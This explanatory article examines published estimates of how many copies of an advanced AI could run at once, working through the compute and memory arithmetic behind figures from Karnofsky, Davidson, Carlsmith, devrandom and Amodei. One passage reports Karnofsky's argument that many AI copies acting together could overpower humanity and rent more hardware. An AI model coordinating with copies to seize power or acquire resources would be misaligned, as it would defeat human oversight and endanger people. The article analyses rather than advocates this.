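# How many AI instances could future models run? The published estimates and their assumptions

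## What is being counted?

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers. Its owner can load the file onto many computers and run it many times at once, with each run working on a different problem. Since the 2010s, researchers, forecasters and the heads of AI companies have published estimates of how many copies of an advanced AI could work at once, ranging from thousands to trillions. The estimates differ partly because authors use the word "copies" to mean different things.

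### Instances, human-equivalents and jobs

An instance is one running session of a model, separate from the others. Someone who gives the same chatbot two tasks in two windows has started two instances. An agent is an instance that uses tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, over many steps. Concurrent agents are agents running at the same time.

Engineers can measure how many agents a computer system can run at once. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, does this with a benchmark called AA-AgentPerf. It replays real sessions of coding agents and finds the largest number of agents the system can sustain while meeting targets for each agent's output speed and the wait before its first output. Looser targets would let more agents share the same chips.

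A human-equivalent is the amount of AI work that matches one person working at normal human speed. One instance that does a translator's week of work in an hour supplies many human-equivalents of translation, but a hundred instances that cannot close a company's accounts supply no human-equivalents of accounting. In 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, used the term "digital workers" for human-equivalents on only those tasks that AI can already do.

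For that reason, the number of human-equivalents is not the number of jobs that AI could replace. Suppose a firm has 100 clerks who each work 40 hours a week, and AI can do 10 hours of each clerk's weekly work. The AI can then take over 1,000 hours a week, the work of 25 full-time clerks. Access to 5,000 human-equivalents of AI labour would not raise that figure unless the firm found more work of the same kind. The other 30 hours of each clerk's week would still need a person. Whether the firm then cuts staff or gives its clerks more of the remaining work depends on the firm and its customers, and can't be worked out from the number of chips.

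### The formula

Nearly every estimate is a version of one division:

**number of workers = (compute pool × share used for inference) ÷ (compute needed to run one worker)**

"Compute" means computing power. The compute pool is the hardware that an estimate assumes is available, which may be the cluster that trained one model, all the chips of one company, or all the AI chips in the world. Authors often state it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. The chips a company owns can differ from the chips it uses, because AI developers rent much of their hardware. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* counts use and distinguishes it from ownership.

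Inference means running a trained model. A developer also needs chips to train new models and run experiments, so only some of its chips are available for inference at any time. An estimate that allocates 100% of them to inference implies that the developer has stopped working on its next model.

Most of the disagreement comes from the denominator, which is the amount of computing one worker needs. To calculate it, an author first has to decide what counts as one worker. For language models, the calculation is usually based on tokens.

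### Tokens, parameters and FLOP

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads or writes, about three quarters of an English word. The model produces its output one token at a time. Its parameters are the numbers in its file, which are set during training. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number performed per second.

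Generating one token takes about 2 FLOP for each parameter in use. Most of a model's work is multiplying inputs by parameters and adding up the products, so each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-generating model, derives the rule this way. A model that uses 100 billion parameters to generate a token needs about 200 billion FLOP to do so.

The simple rule omits the arithmetic a model does to compare its current position with the preceding text each time it produces a token. The formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) includes this as a second term, proportional to the length of the text. For the standard design in that paper, the second term equals the first when the number of tokens reaches 12 times the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model). With a width of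 8,192, that happens at about 98,000 tokens. Agents can pass that length on long tasks, and the simple rule would then count only half the arithmetic or less. Newer designs have removed much of this extra arithmetic. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that lengthening the text from about 4,000 tokens to a million raises the arithmetic per generated token by only a quarter.

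The rule counts only active parameters, the ones a model uses to process a given token. In many recent models, which have a design called a mixture of experts, these are a small share of the total. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters in its main body but activates 16 billion when it generates a token and 8 billion when it reads one. By the 2-FLOP rule, it needs about 32 billion FLOP per generated token, while a model of the same size with every parameter active would need 1.1 trillion. For this model, confusing total with active parameters would make the estimated number of workers wrong by a factor of more than 30.

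### Why memory often sets the limit

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If arithmetic were the only limit, one chip could generate about 31,000 tokens per second from a model with 16 billion active parameters. Real systems generate far fewer, mostly because the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory before it can compute with them.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time per token, in the simplest case of one chip and short texts, as the larger of two quantities:

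- the time to read the parameters, which is their size in bytes divided by the speed of the memory;
- the time to do the arithmetic, which is 2 FLOP × parameters × the number of requests being served together, divided by the chip's FLOP/s.

A small model with 8 billion parameters occupies 16 gigabytes (GB) at two bytes per parameter. An H100 reads its memory at 3.3 terabytes per second, so one pass through the parameters takes about 4.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes 0.016 milliseconds. With a single user, the arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time.

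Serving many users together, which engineers call batching, lets the chip read the parameters once and use them for everyone's next token. By Erdil's formula, reading the parameters and doing the arithmetic take equal time on an H100 at a batch of about 300 requests. Up to that point, each additional request adds almost no time.

This arrangement works poorly for long texts. Each instance has a context, the text it is working from, and the system stores intermediate results for every token of it in a KV cache so it doesn't have to recompute them. Users can share the parameters, but each has a separate cache, and in standard designs the chip must read that whole cache again for every new token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) calculates the sizes for several models. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 140 GB of parameters, and a single context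 of 128,000 tokens adds 42.9 GB, so four such contexts take up more memory than the parameters.

When reading a prompt, however, the system can process all the tokens at the same time. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, note that arithmetic is often the limit when the model reads a prompt, while memory is the limit when it generates. Hardware trends have made the memory limit worse. By their figures, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips (for 64-bit numbers) rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while the speed of the chips' memory rose only 17-fold.

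Hardware can run short of memory capacity as well as memory bandwidth. A mixture-of-experts model saves arithmetic, but the hardware must still hold all of its parameters. At one byte per parameter, the main body of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would fill seven 80 GB H100s before any agent started work. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) describes this as a forced purchase, because the buyer needs several chips for their memory alone and their arithmetic units then have little to do. Erdil considers capacity the lesser problem on Nvidia hardware. An H100 takes about 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory once, so at speeds above roughly 41 tokens per second it could not use more memory. Capacity matters most for slower agents with long contexts.

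The memory an agent needs also depends on the model's design. DeepSeek's engineers have cut the main part of the cache to 890 bytes per token of context, 437 times less than in the company's first model. Llama 3 70B needs about 330,000 bytes per token.

H100-equivalents are therefore an unreliable unit for counting agents. Epoch AI's index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once, assuming each request stores 262,000 tokens of context. According to a Russian news report on the index, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the total capacity for running agents across all AI chips sold to date grew 4.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while their total peak arithmetic speed grew 2.6-fold. An estimate based only on arithmetic speed would have missed much of the growth in capacity. However, the index is calculated, and when Epoch AI checked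 it on one real model, Nvidia's GB300 chip delivered about half the predicted output.

### From instances to human-equivalents

An instance becomes a number of human-equivalents through three multiplications:

**human-equivalents = instances × hours × speed × quality**

A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so an agent that runs all week supplies about 4.2 times an employee's hours, whatever the quality of its work. This assumes that the agent always has work to do. Dividing all the tokens generated in 24 hours by the tokens a person gets through in an 8-hour day already includes a factor of three for the longer day, so multiplying the result by 4.2 would count those extra hours twice.

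Speed should mean the time taken to finish a task. Tokens per second are a poor substitute, because an agent can produce a lot of text for a small result. Totals that include the tokens an agent reads are even worse. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that more than 85% of agent tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, come from stored prompts that the agents are rereading. Those tokens take up memory but don't measure work done.

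Quality is the hardest of the three to estimate. It has to account for failed attempts and the time people spend checking the output, and it differs from task to task. It is zero for work that AI cannot do at all, however many instances are running.

### An invented example

Suppose a company uses 800 of its 1,600 H100 chips for inference, in 100 servers of eight. Its model has 100 billion parameters, all active, so each token takes 200 billion FLOP. If the chips achieve 10% of their peak speed, together they deliver 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, enough for 400,000 tokens per second. If each agent generates 25 tokens per second, and reading new text takes negligible compute, the company can run 16,000 agents at once, or 160 per server.

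The agents also have to fit in memory. A server has 640 GB, and the model takes 100 GB at one byte per parameter. If each token of context needs as much memory as in Llama 3 70B, the contexts of 160 agents, at 10,000 tokens each, take up about 524 GB in total and just fit alongside the model. If every agent has a context of 128,000 tokens, only 12 fit on a server, and the company can run 1,200 agents on the same chips. With a cache as small as DeepSeek's, each long context would take about 0.12 GB, and memory size would no longer be the limit.

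The 16,000 agents with short contexts run all week, so they supply the hours of 67,200 employees. If each agent finishes a task in half the time a person would take, but only a quarter of the results are usable, the agents amount to 67,200 × 2 × 0.25 = 33,600 human-equivalents. The next table keeps the chips and the model fixed and changes only the definition of a worker.

| One worker is... | Number of workers |
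|---|---|
| one running agent | 16,000 |
| 40 hours of agent time a week | 67,200 |
| the same, adjusted for speed and quality | 33,600 |
| 5 tokens per second for 40 hours a week | 336,000 |
| 40 hours of human work a week, on harder tasks where an agent needs 500,000 tokens to match one human hour | about 12,100 |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s around the clock, a figure some authors use for the human brain | 80 |

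The largest answer is 4,200 times the smallest. Defining a worker by the brain figure gives each one enough computing for this model to generate 5,000 tokens per second, 1,000 times the rate of a worker defined as 5 tokens per second. The remaining factor of 4.2 comes from different assumptions about the length of the working week.

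## How many copies follow if each needs as much computing power as a brain?

The oldest estimates count one worker for each human brain's worth of computing power, on the assumption that a computer with that much power could do what a person does. In the invented example, this definition gave the smallest answer, 80 workers on 800 chips. It gives hundreds of millions and even trillions of workers for the far larger amounts of computing power that forecasters have imagined for the future.

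### Emulated brains

The economist Robin Hanson described a society of copied brains in *The Age of Em* (2016). An "em", or brain emulation, is a particular person's brain scanned in fine detail and run as software. Hanson expected employers to make huge numbers of copies of a few hundred very productive people, until competition pushed an em's wage down to roughly the cost of its hardware. He thought the em population could reach trillions. He also assumed that an em's cost would be roughly proportional to its speed, and that a typical em would run about 1,000 times faster than a person. A computer that runs one typical em could therefore run about 1,000 ems at human speed instead.

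Hanson derived his population from wages and hardware prices rather than by dividing a known stock of chips by a fixed requirement per copy. The computing power an emulation needs depends on how much biological detail it must include. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 estimates. Simulating the brain as a network of cells that send each other pulses would take 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Adding the electrical behaviour within each cell would raise that to 10²², and adding the cell's chemistry would raise it to 10²⁵. They estimated that $1 million of ordinary computers could supply those amounts in 2042, 2068 and 2087 respectively, at the earliest.

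### Carlsmith's estimate of the brain

An AI doesn't have to imitate a brain's cells to do the same tasks. Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), compares four methods of estimating how much computing power those tasks require. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for the report.

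He gave most weight to a method that counts signals between nerve cells. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between those cells, and each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals per second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

His other methods were less direct. One takes the computing power that computers need to do the job of one part of the visual system and scales it up to the whole brain. Another sets an upper limit using the brain's energy supply and the minimum energy that computation physically requires. The last, which he only sketched, starts from the amount of information that the brain's parts can send each other.

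Carlsmith concluded that it is more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, and gave a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. He stressed that neuroscientists have reached no consensus, and that his training is in philosophy. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, one worker needs the full peak speed of one H100. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, could run about 400 workers.

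He asked whether a given amount of computing power is enough, which is easier to answer than what the least amount would be. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and someone has the right software, dividing the total available computing power by that figure gives a minimum number of workers, because more efficient software would allow more.

### From one brain to the cost of training

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague, used the brain figure in a 2020 report on "biological anchors" to forecast when developers could afford to train an AI that would transform the world. As Scott Alexander explains in *Biological Anchors*, an essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, she started with the brain's computing power, estimated how much computing it would take to train a model of comparable size, and worked out the year someone could pay for it.

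Alexander gives Cotra's figures as about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the finished model and roughly 10³³ FLOP for training it. Tom Davidson, who later extended her work at Open Philanthropy, gave her median for training as 10³⁵ FLOP. Cotra was not trying to count copies, but a count can be derived from her figures. The same amount of computation used for training would run the model for a total of 3 billion years by Alexander's figures, or 300 billion with Davidson's training figure.

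### Karnofsky's several hundred million copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made this calculation explicit in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog, Cold Takes. He imagined the first human-level AI arriving around 2036 as a single system able to do anything a person can do while working remotely. He wrote that whoever created it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each with the computing power used to create it.

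His fifth footnote gives the arithmetic:

**10³⁰ FLOP to train ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to run = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years**

The training figure was ten times what Cotra's report expected to be available for a training run in 2036. Karnofsky described the running figure as about a tenth of the report's central estimate. That description matches the report's estimate for the brain, but in Alexander's account the finished model needs ten times as much computing power as the brain. If each copy needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, the total from the same 10³⁰ FLOP falls to about 3 million copies. Karnofsky noted that using the report's central figures for both training and running would increase his total, because training would then use much more computing power.

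The footnote gives a total running time, so the number of copies working at once depends on how fast the owner uses it up. If the training lasted a year, the same computers could run 317 million copies at once. If it lasted 100 days, they could run 1.2 billion, but would use up the 10³⁰ FLOP in 100 days. In either case the copies work around the clock. Using the 168-hour week from the previous section, their total hours equal what about 1.3 billion full-time employees work in a year.

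Karnofsky noted that his total was more than 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He wanted to show that AIs no cleverer than people could still overpower humanity if they worked together. He treated the number as a starting point, since the copies could earn money to rent more hardware.

The large number of copies depends on training being much less efficient than human learning. The *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson's full 2023 study, quotes Cotra's estimate of the computing a brain does while a person grows up and learns: 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds, or until about age 32, which comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. If an AI could learn that efficiently, the computing used to train it could run only 32 copies for a year. Karnofsky's population is so large because the computing he assumes for training could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, ten million times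 the 10⁹ seconds of human learning.

Cotra doubted that an AI could learn with so little computing. In a passage quoted in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, she says the idea implies a substantial chance that developers could already have trained a transformative model with less computing than the largest training run of 2019, which used about 10²³ FLOP. The essay argues in response that the brain learns by a fundamentally different kind of algorithm, which nobody had yet built. If that is right, the computing used in training would no longer be a useful guide to the number of copies, which would be limited by how many suitable chips the developer could get.

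### Davidson's three trillion

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) asked how quickly AI would go from being able to automate 20% of the world's mental work to being able to automate all of it. Davidson counted work as automated only if there were enough AI copies to replace everyone doing it. He used AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do virtually every mental task a person can.

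In one passage he assumed that training an AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP and running one takes 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. He also assumed that the training uses 10% of all the computing available that year, and that another 10% goes to AGIs doing research on AI software. Those AGIs then have 10³⁶ FLOP for a year of about 31.5 million seconds, or 3.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP/s. Dividing by 10¹⁶ gives 3.2 trillion AGIs, which agrees with his figure of about 3 trillion.

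This was a conditional example, not a forecast. The year's total of 10³⁷ FLOP would require about 300 trillion H100s running at peak speed, around 40,000 for every person alive. Davidson used the example to argue that AGI might arrive sooner than the computing power needed to train it suggests. Developers with that much computing power could get the same work from weaker models by running each one for much longer, so they would be unlikely to wait until they had the 10³⁶ FLOP for training. By his reasoning, the conditions that produce 3 trillion copies would probably never arise.

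### Lower and higher figures for the brain

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, argued that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is more than enough. He accepted Carlsmith's method but chose lower inputs: at most 10¹⁴ signals per second and 1 FLOP for each. He then argued for a further cut, because a programmer who understood how the brain learns could write its learning method directly for a chip without simulating nerve cells. He put this cut at perhaps 100-fold, but said he was stating the number without justification.

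He compared this with multiplying two numbers on a laptop. The laptop can do the multiplication itself, or it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same, which takes vastly more work. He later added the real case of a programmer who wanted a perfectly faithful imitation of a 1990 games console and struggled to run it at full speed on a PC with a clock 1,000 times faster than the console's. Less exact imitations had run well on the PCs of the 1990s.

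Byrnes estimated a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming PC of January 2023 could run a human-level AI at human speed. By "human-level" he meant able to invent new science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann could, and he allowed a few years of work on efficiency after the first such AI. About 130,000 of the graphics cards he had in mind had already been sold, mostly to individuals. If he was right, those cards alone could run one copy each.

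A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objected that such a card reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies full grids of numbers. Most pairs of nearby brain cells aren't connected, so a brain model laid out as a full grid would consist mostly of zeros, and the card would spend most of its time multiplying by them. The commenter put the requirement nearer 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which would cut the number of copies by a factor of 1,000. This objection applies to software that models the brain's wiring, which Byrnes did not think necessary. The median of 108 forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus was also well above his estimate, at 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for an AI passing a less demanding test of human parity, five years after the first success.

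Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) gave the highest estimate, that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest. This doesn't directly contradict Carlsmith's estimate of how much computing power would be enough, because an AI might do the same work with fewer operations. They also gave an 80% chance that an AGI would need between one ten-thousandth of the brain's computing power and 10,000 times as much.

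The next table keeps Karnofsky's 10³⁰ FLOP, spread over one year, and changes only the cost of one worker.

| FLOP/s per worker | Source of the figure | Copies running for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | bottom of Carlsmith's range | 3.2 billion |
| 10¹⁴ | Byrnes; Karnofsky | 317 million |
| 10¹⁵ | Carlsmith's "more likely than not" figure | 32 million |
| 10¹⁷ | top of Carlsmith's range | 317,000 |
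| 10¹⁸ | simplest emulation listed by AI Impacts | 32,000 |
| 10²⁰ | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, low | 317 |
| 10²¹ | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, high | 32 |

With the same computers, Byrnes's figure implies about as many copies as the United States has people. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figure implies one million to ten million times fewer, somewhere between the number of people in a school class and in a small company.

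A high estimate of the brain's computing power also makes each copy expensive to run. The *Takeoff speeds report* put the rent for 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at about $10 an hour, based on a chip that supplied 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for $1 an hour. At that price, a copy that needs 10²⁰ FLOP/s would cost $1 million an hour. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 16% chance that running one human-equivalent would cost less than $25 an hour by 2043. That probability assumes that people have already invented the necessary algorithms (60%) and a way for AIs to learn faster than humans (40%). Their figures imply about a 4% chance of all three.

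Their 16% follows fairly closely from their other assumptions. They expected hardware to improve by no more than about 100-fold. At the 2023 rent, $25 would then buy about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for an hour, several hundred times less than their lowest figure for the brain. An AI could meet the target only if it needed far less computing power than they thought a brain uses. The chance of that is about 19% if their 80% is spread evenly across the range (on a logarithmic scale) and the remaining 20% is split between the two ends. Most of their pessimism about cost therefore comes from the brain figure. Someone who accepted Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would conclude that the target had already been met, at $10 an hour.

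### What the anchor assumes about software

Forecasters can use an estimate of the brain's computing power to judge how much hardware might be enough for human-level AI, assuming someone has software that uses the hardware as well as the brain uses its own. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, made a similar comparison in 1988, estimating a brain's computing power at about 10¹³ FLOP/s, and predicted human-level AI by 2010. According to Alexander, computers reached Moravec's projected 2010 processing power two years early, but human-level AI did not arrive.

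Software can also use more or less computing power than a brain for the same work. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson guessed that the first AGI might be 10 to 100 times less efficient than a brain, or worse, because developers rarely optimise the first version of anything. He also thought that later versions could improve by a factor of 1,000 or more. On these guesses, and taking 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, the computers in the table would at first run between 320,000 and 3.2 million copies. A few years later, after a 1,000-fold improvement, they would run between 320 million and 3.2 billion.

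The anchor also leaves out memory. Carlsmith assumed for simplicity that a computer would have enough memory, and fast enough connections, to keep its arithmetic units busy. He warned that his figures therefore don't show which real computers could match a brain. Estimates of the memory needed differ almost as widely as those of arithmetic. Byrnes argued that a brain's learned knowledge comes to at most about 100 billion bits, or 12.5 GB, so one 80 GB H100 could hold six copies. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich in which the connection strengths alone would have filled 10,000 terabytes. Storing them would take 125,000 H100s.

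### Why language models weaken it

When these authors chose their brain figures, no AI came close to doing a person's whole job, so the brain was the only working example they could measure. Today's language models do part of that work, and researchers can directly calculate how much computing power they use. These models aren't built like brains, and the amounts are very different from the brain figures.

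DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs about 32 billion FLOP per token, so an agent that uses it to write 25 tokens per second needs 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would cover the arithmetic for 1,250 such agents. Doing one person's work would take the full 10¹⁵ FLOP/s only if the model had to generate about 112 million tokens for each hour of human work. It might need that many on a task it can barely do and far fewer on one it does well, and an estimate of the brain's computing power can't be used to tell which case applies.

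Narrower programs show the same problem. Byrnes quotes a 2018 remark by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, that playing chess much better than a person takes far less computation than an insect's brain performs. People use their whole brains to play chess, so an estimate based on the human brain would have greatly overstated the computing power a chess program needs. He thought that science makes better use of the human brain than chess does, but that nobody could say how much better.

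The brain figure would be more informative about an AI that learned the way a brain does. Byrnes had such a system in mind, and was confident that inventing new science at von Neumann's level would require important new ideas. He thought a much larger language model might pass the less demanding Metaculus test by brute force, and could then need far more than 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. For language models, forecasters now mostly count tokens, and Epoch AI used a brain figure in 2025 only as a cross-check.

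## How many copies could the computers that trained a model run?

For a language model, forecasters can calculate the computation each copy needs from the model's number of parameters, instead of using an estimate for the human brain. Training the model occupies a large group of chips for months, and the owner can use the same chips to run copies when training ends. Forecasters can therefore use the training run to estimate how much computing power is available for those copies. In his 2022 estimate, Karnofsky also assumed that the training computers would be reused, but he based the computation needed for each copy on the brain.

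### Davidson's 300,000 copies of GPT-4

Tom Davidson made the calculation for OpenAI's GPT-4 in a 2023 Planned Obsolescence blog post, *Continuous doesn't mean slow*. He started with an outside estimate that training GPT-4 took about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. He assumed training lasted four months, or about 10 million seconds, so the chips must have performed about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

To get the cost of a token he needed the number of parameters, which OpenAI had not disclosed. He inferred it from "Chinchilla scaling", a research finding that a training budget goes furthest when the developer uses about 20 tokens of text for each parameter. A budget of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP then implies about 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens. At 2 FLOP per parameter, each generated token costs 10¹² FLOP:

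**3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s ÷ 10¹² FLOP per token = 3 million tokens per second**

If each copy processes 10 tokens per second, the chips can run 300,000 copies at once. Davidson noted that the chips don't have enough memory to hold 300,000 separate sets of parameters, but they don't need to, because many copies can share one set. He did not count the memory that each copy needs for its own context.

He then imagined a GPT-5 with ten times the parameters and ten times the training text, and a GPT-6 larger by the same factors again. He estimated that OpenAI could run millions of copies of this GPT-5 and tens of millions of this GPT-6. He defined both models by their size, so his figures don't apply to any models OpenAI sells under those names.

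The 300,000 copies of GPT-4 are instances, and Davidson did not claim that each could do a person's job. For GPT-6, he converted instances into human-equivalents by assuming that each token would be as useful for AI research as a tenth of a second of thought by an average OpenAI researcher. A copy producing 10 tokens per second would then match one researcher. If OpenAI had 300 such researchers, 30 million copies would multiply its research staff by 100,000. That figure is so large mainly because of the assumption about quality, which can't be tested by counting chips.

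### Why the size of the model cancels out

Davidson's result follows from a general formula. During training, a model first processes each token as it would in ordinary use, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. The training software then calculates how to adjust every parameter, which takes about 4 more FLOP per parameter. Let N be the number of parameters in use, D the number of training tokens, T the length of the training in seconds, and r the number of tokens per second that one copy generates.

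- Training takes 6 × N × D FLOP, so the chips deliver 6ND ÷ T FLOP/s.
- One copy needs 2 × N × r FLOP/s.
- Dividing the first by the second gives **copies = 3D ÷ (T × r)**.

N cancels out because a model ten times larger takes ten times as much compute to train and ten times as much to run, so the chips used to train it can run the same number of copies as before. The factor of 3 remains because training on a token takes three times as much compute as generating one. In the time it takes to train a model on 10 trillion tokens, the same chips could generate 30 trillion.

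Davidson's figures for GPT-4 give 3 × 10¹³ ÷ (10⁷ × 10) = 300,000 copies. The tenfold increases in training text raise this to 3 million for his GPT-5 and 30 million for his GPT-6. The tenfold increases in parameters are meant to make the model more capable, but they don't affect the number of copies.

They do change how much hardware the developer needs. Each step multiplies the training computation by 100, and Davidson kept the training time the same, so the developer needs 100 times the computing power. His GPT-6 would need 3 × 10²² FLOP/s. That is the peak speed of 30 million H100s, or 1.5 times the combined computing power of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. The model would also need 1,000 trillion tokens of training text, about 67 times what Meta used for Llama 3.

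In the formula, the number of copies also depends on how long training takes. A developer that takes twice as long to train the same model needs half as many chips, and can therefore run only half as many copies on them afterwards.

### A million copies of Llama 3

Another way to estimate the available computing power is to count the chips, as *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (devrandom, 2024) does for Meta's Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters. A "compute overhang" exists if there is already enough hardware to run many copies of a powerful AI by the time someone develops the software for it.

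devrandom took a throughput of 2,000 tokens per second for one H100, a training cluster of about 24,000 of them, and 40 tokens per second for each instance. The post originally put the result at 1.6 million instances. A reader pointed out that this came from dividing by 30 instead of 40, and the corrected figure is 1.2 million. From there devrandom argued that about a million copies of a human-level AI would be available as soon as its training ended, and that together they might amount to a superintelligence.

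The cluster was larger than this model required. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The 24,000 chips would finish that in about 11 days if they were as efficient at training as devrandom assumed they were at generating text. Meta was also training a model with about 400 billion parameters when the post appeared. If throughput falls in proportion to model size, the same cluster could run only 210,000 copies of that model.

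To apply the ratio to a human-level AI, devrandom compared the AI's likely training data with a person's. Someone who takes in 10 million bits per second for 20 years receives about 6 × 10¹⁵ bits, while Llama 3's training text was about 2 × 10¹⁴ bits. Devrandom treats these as comparable, although they differ by a factor of 30. If an AI needed 30 times more training text and trained for the same length of time, then by the formula above its owner would have enough chips to run 30 times more copies.

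One commenter objected that the post counted arithmetic but ignored memory, and the figures for Llama 3 in the first section support the objection. At 2,000 tokens per second per chip, a server of eight H100s has to hold 400 instances. The parameters take up 140 GB of the server's 640 GB of memory, leaving 1.25 GB per instance. That is enough for a context of about 3,800 tokens, but an agent working on a large program needs far more. With contexts of 128,000 tokens, only 11 instances fit on a server, and the cluster can run 33,000 instead of 1.2 million.

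The commenter expected the problem to grow. If human-level AI took 100 trillion parameters, and each instance's private memory were 1% of the model's size, a million instances would need around 10 million chips. The guess of 100 trillion parameters is much less certain than the memory arithmetic, and newer designs such as DeepSeek's need far less memory for each token of context.

devrandom also gave two reasons why the overhang might be smaller. Developers might reach human-level performance earlier by combining many weaker models, at a higher hardware cost for each worker. Or they might discover a method of training that needs smaller clusters.

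### Amodei's country of geniuses

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, used the same reasoning in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of instances of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He wrote that the resources used to train the model could be reused to run these instances, and that this matched the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. Each instance would take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

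Amodei did not publish a calculation like Davidson's, but the formula shows what his claim requires. Suppose human speed is 10 tokens per second, as Davidson assumed, and each instance runs ten times faster. For the chips from a 100-day training run to support a million instances, the developer would have to train the model on about 290 trillion tokens, 19 times as many as Llama 3 was trained on. At 100 times human speed, the model would need ten times as many tokens as that. Both figures would be lower if human speed were assumed to be slower, or if the instances ran on more chips than one training cluster contains.

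A million instances working around the clock at ten times human speed would produce far more than a million people could, so Amodei's "millions" and Davidson's 30 million are comparable only once they are adjusted to the same speed. Whether the owner can run copies faster without running fewer of them is a separate question.

### What later models changed

Developers no longer build and train models the way Davidson assumed for GPT-4. Some of the changes raise the number of copies and others lower it.

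Chinchilla scaling minimises the cost of training, but a company with many customers can save money overall by training a smaller model on more text, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on about 214 tokens per parameter, more than ten times the Chinchilla ratio. If OpenAI had used its 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at that ratio, the model would have had about 150 billion parameters, and the training chips could have run about 980,000 copies.

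Mixture-of-experts models also need less compute per token than dense models of the same total size. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's design, but outside estimates give it 1.76 trillion parameters, with perhaps a tenth active for any one token. Each token would then require about 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP, a third of Davidson's figure, and the same chips could run about 850,000 copies. The formula still works for such a model because the number of active parameters appears in both the training compute and the running compute, and cancels out. As with DeepSeek's model, the owner must still store every parameter, which at one byte each takes the memory of 22 H100s.

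Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts at a problem and the training software reinforces the successful ones. Generating each token in those attempts takes 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes another 6. If the software trains on all of the generated tokens, the formula's factor of 3 becomes 4 for that part of the training.

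The reasoning matters much more when the model is working. Davidson's standard for GPT-6 was that each token should accomplish as much as a tenth of a second of expert thought. If a model needs ten tokens of reasoning to do that, it takes ten instances to match one person, and his 30 million human-equivalents become 3 million. The correction varies by task.

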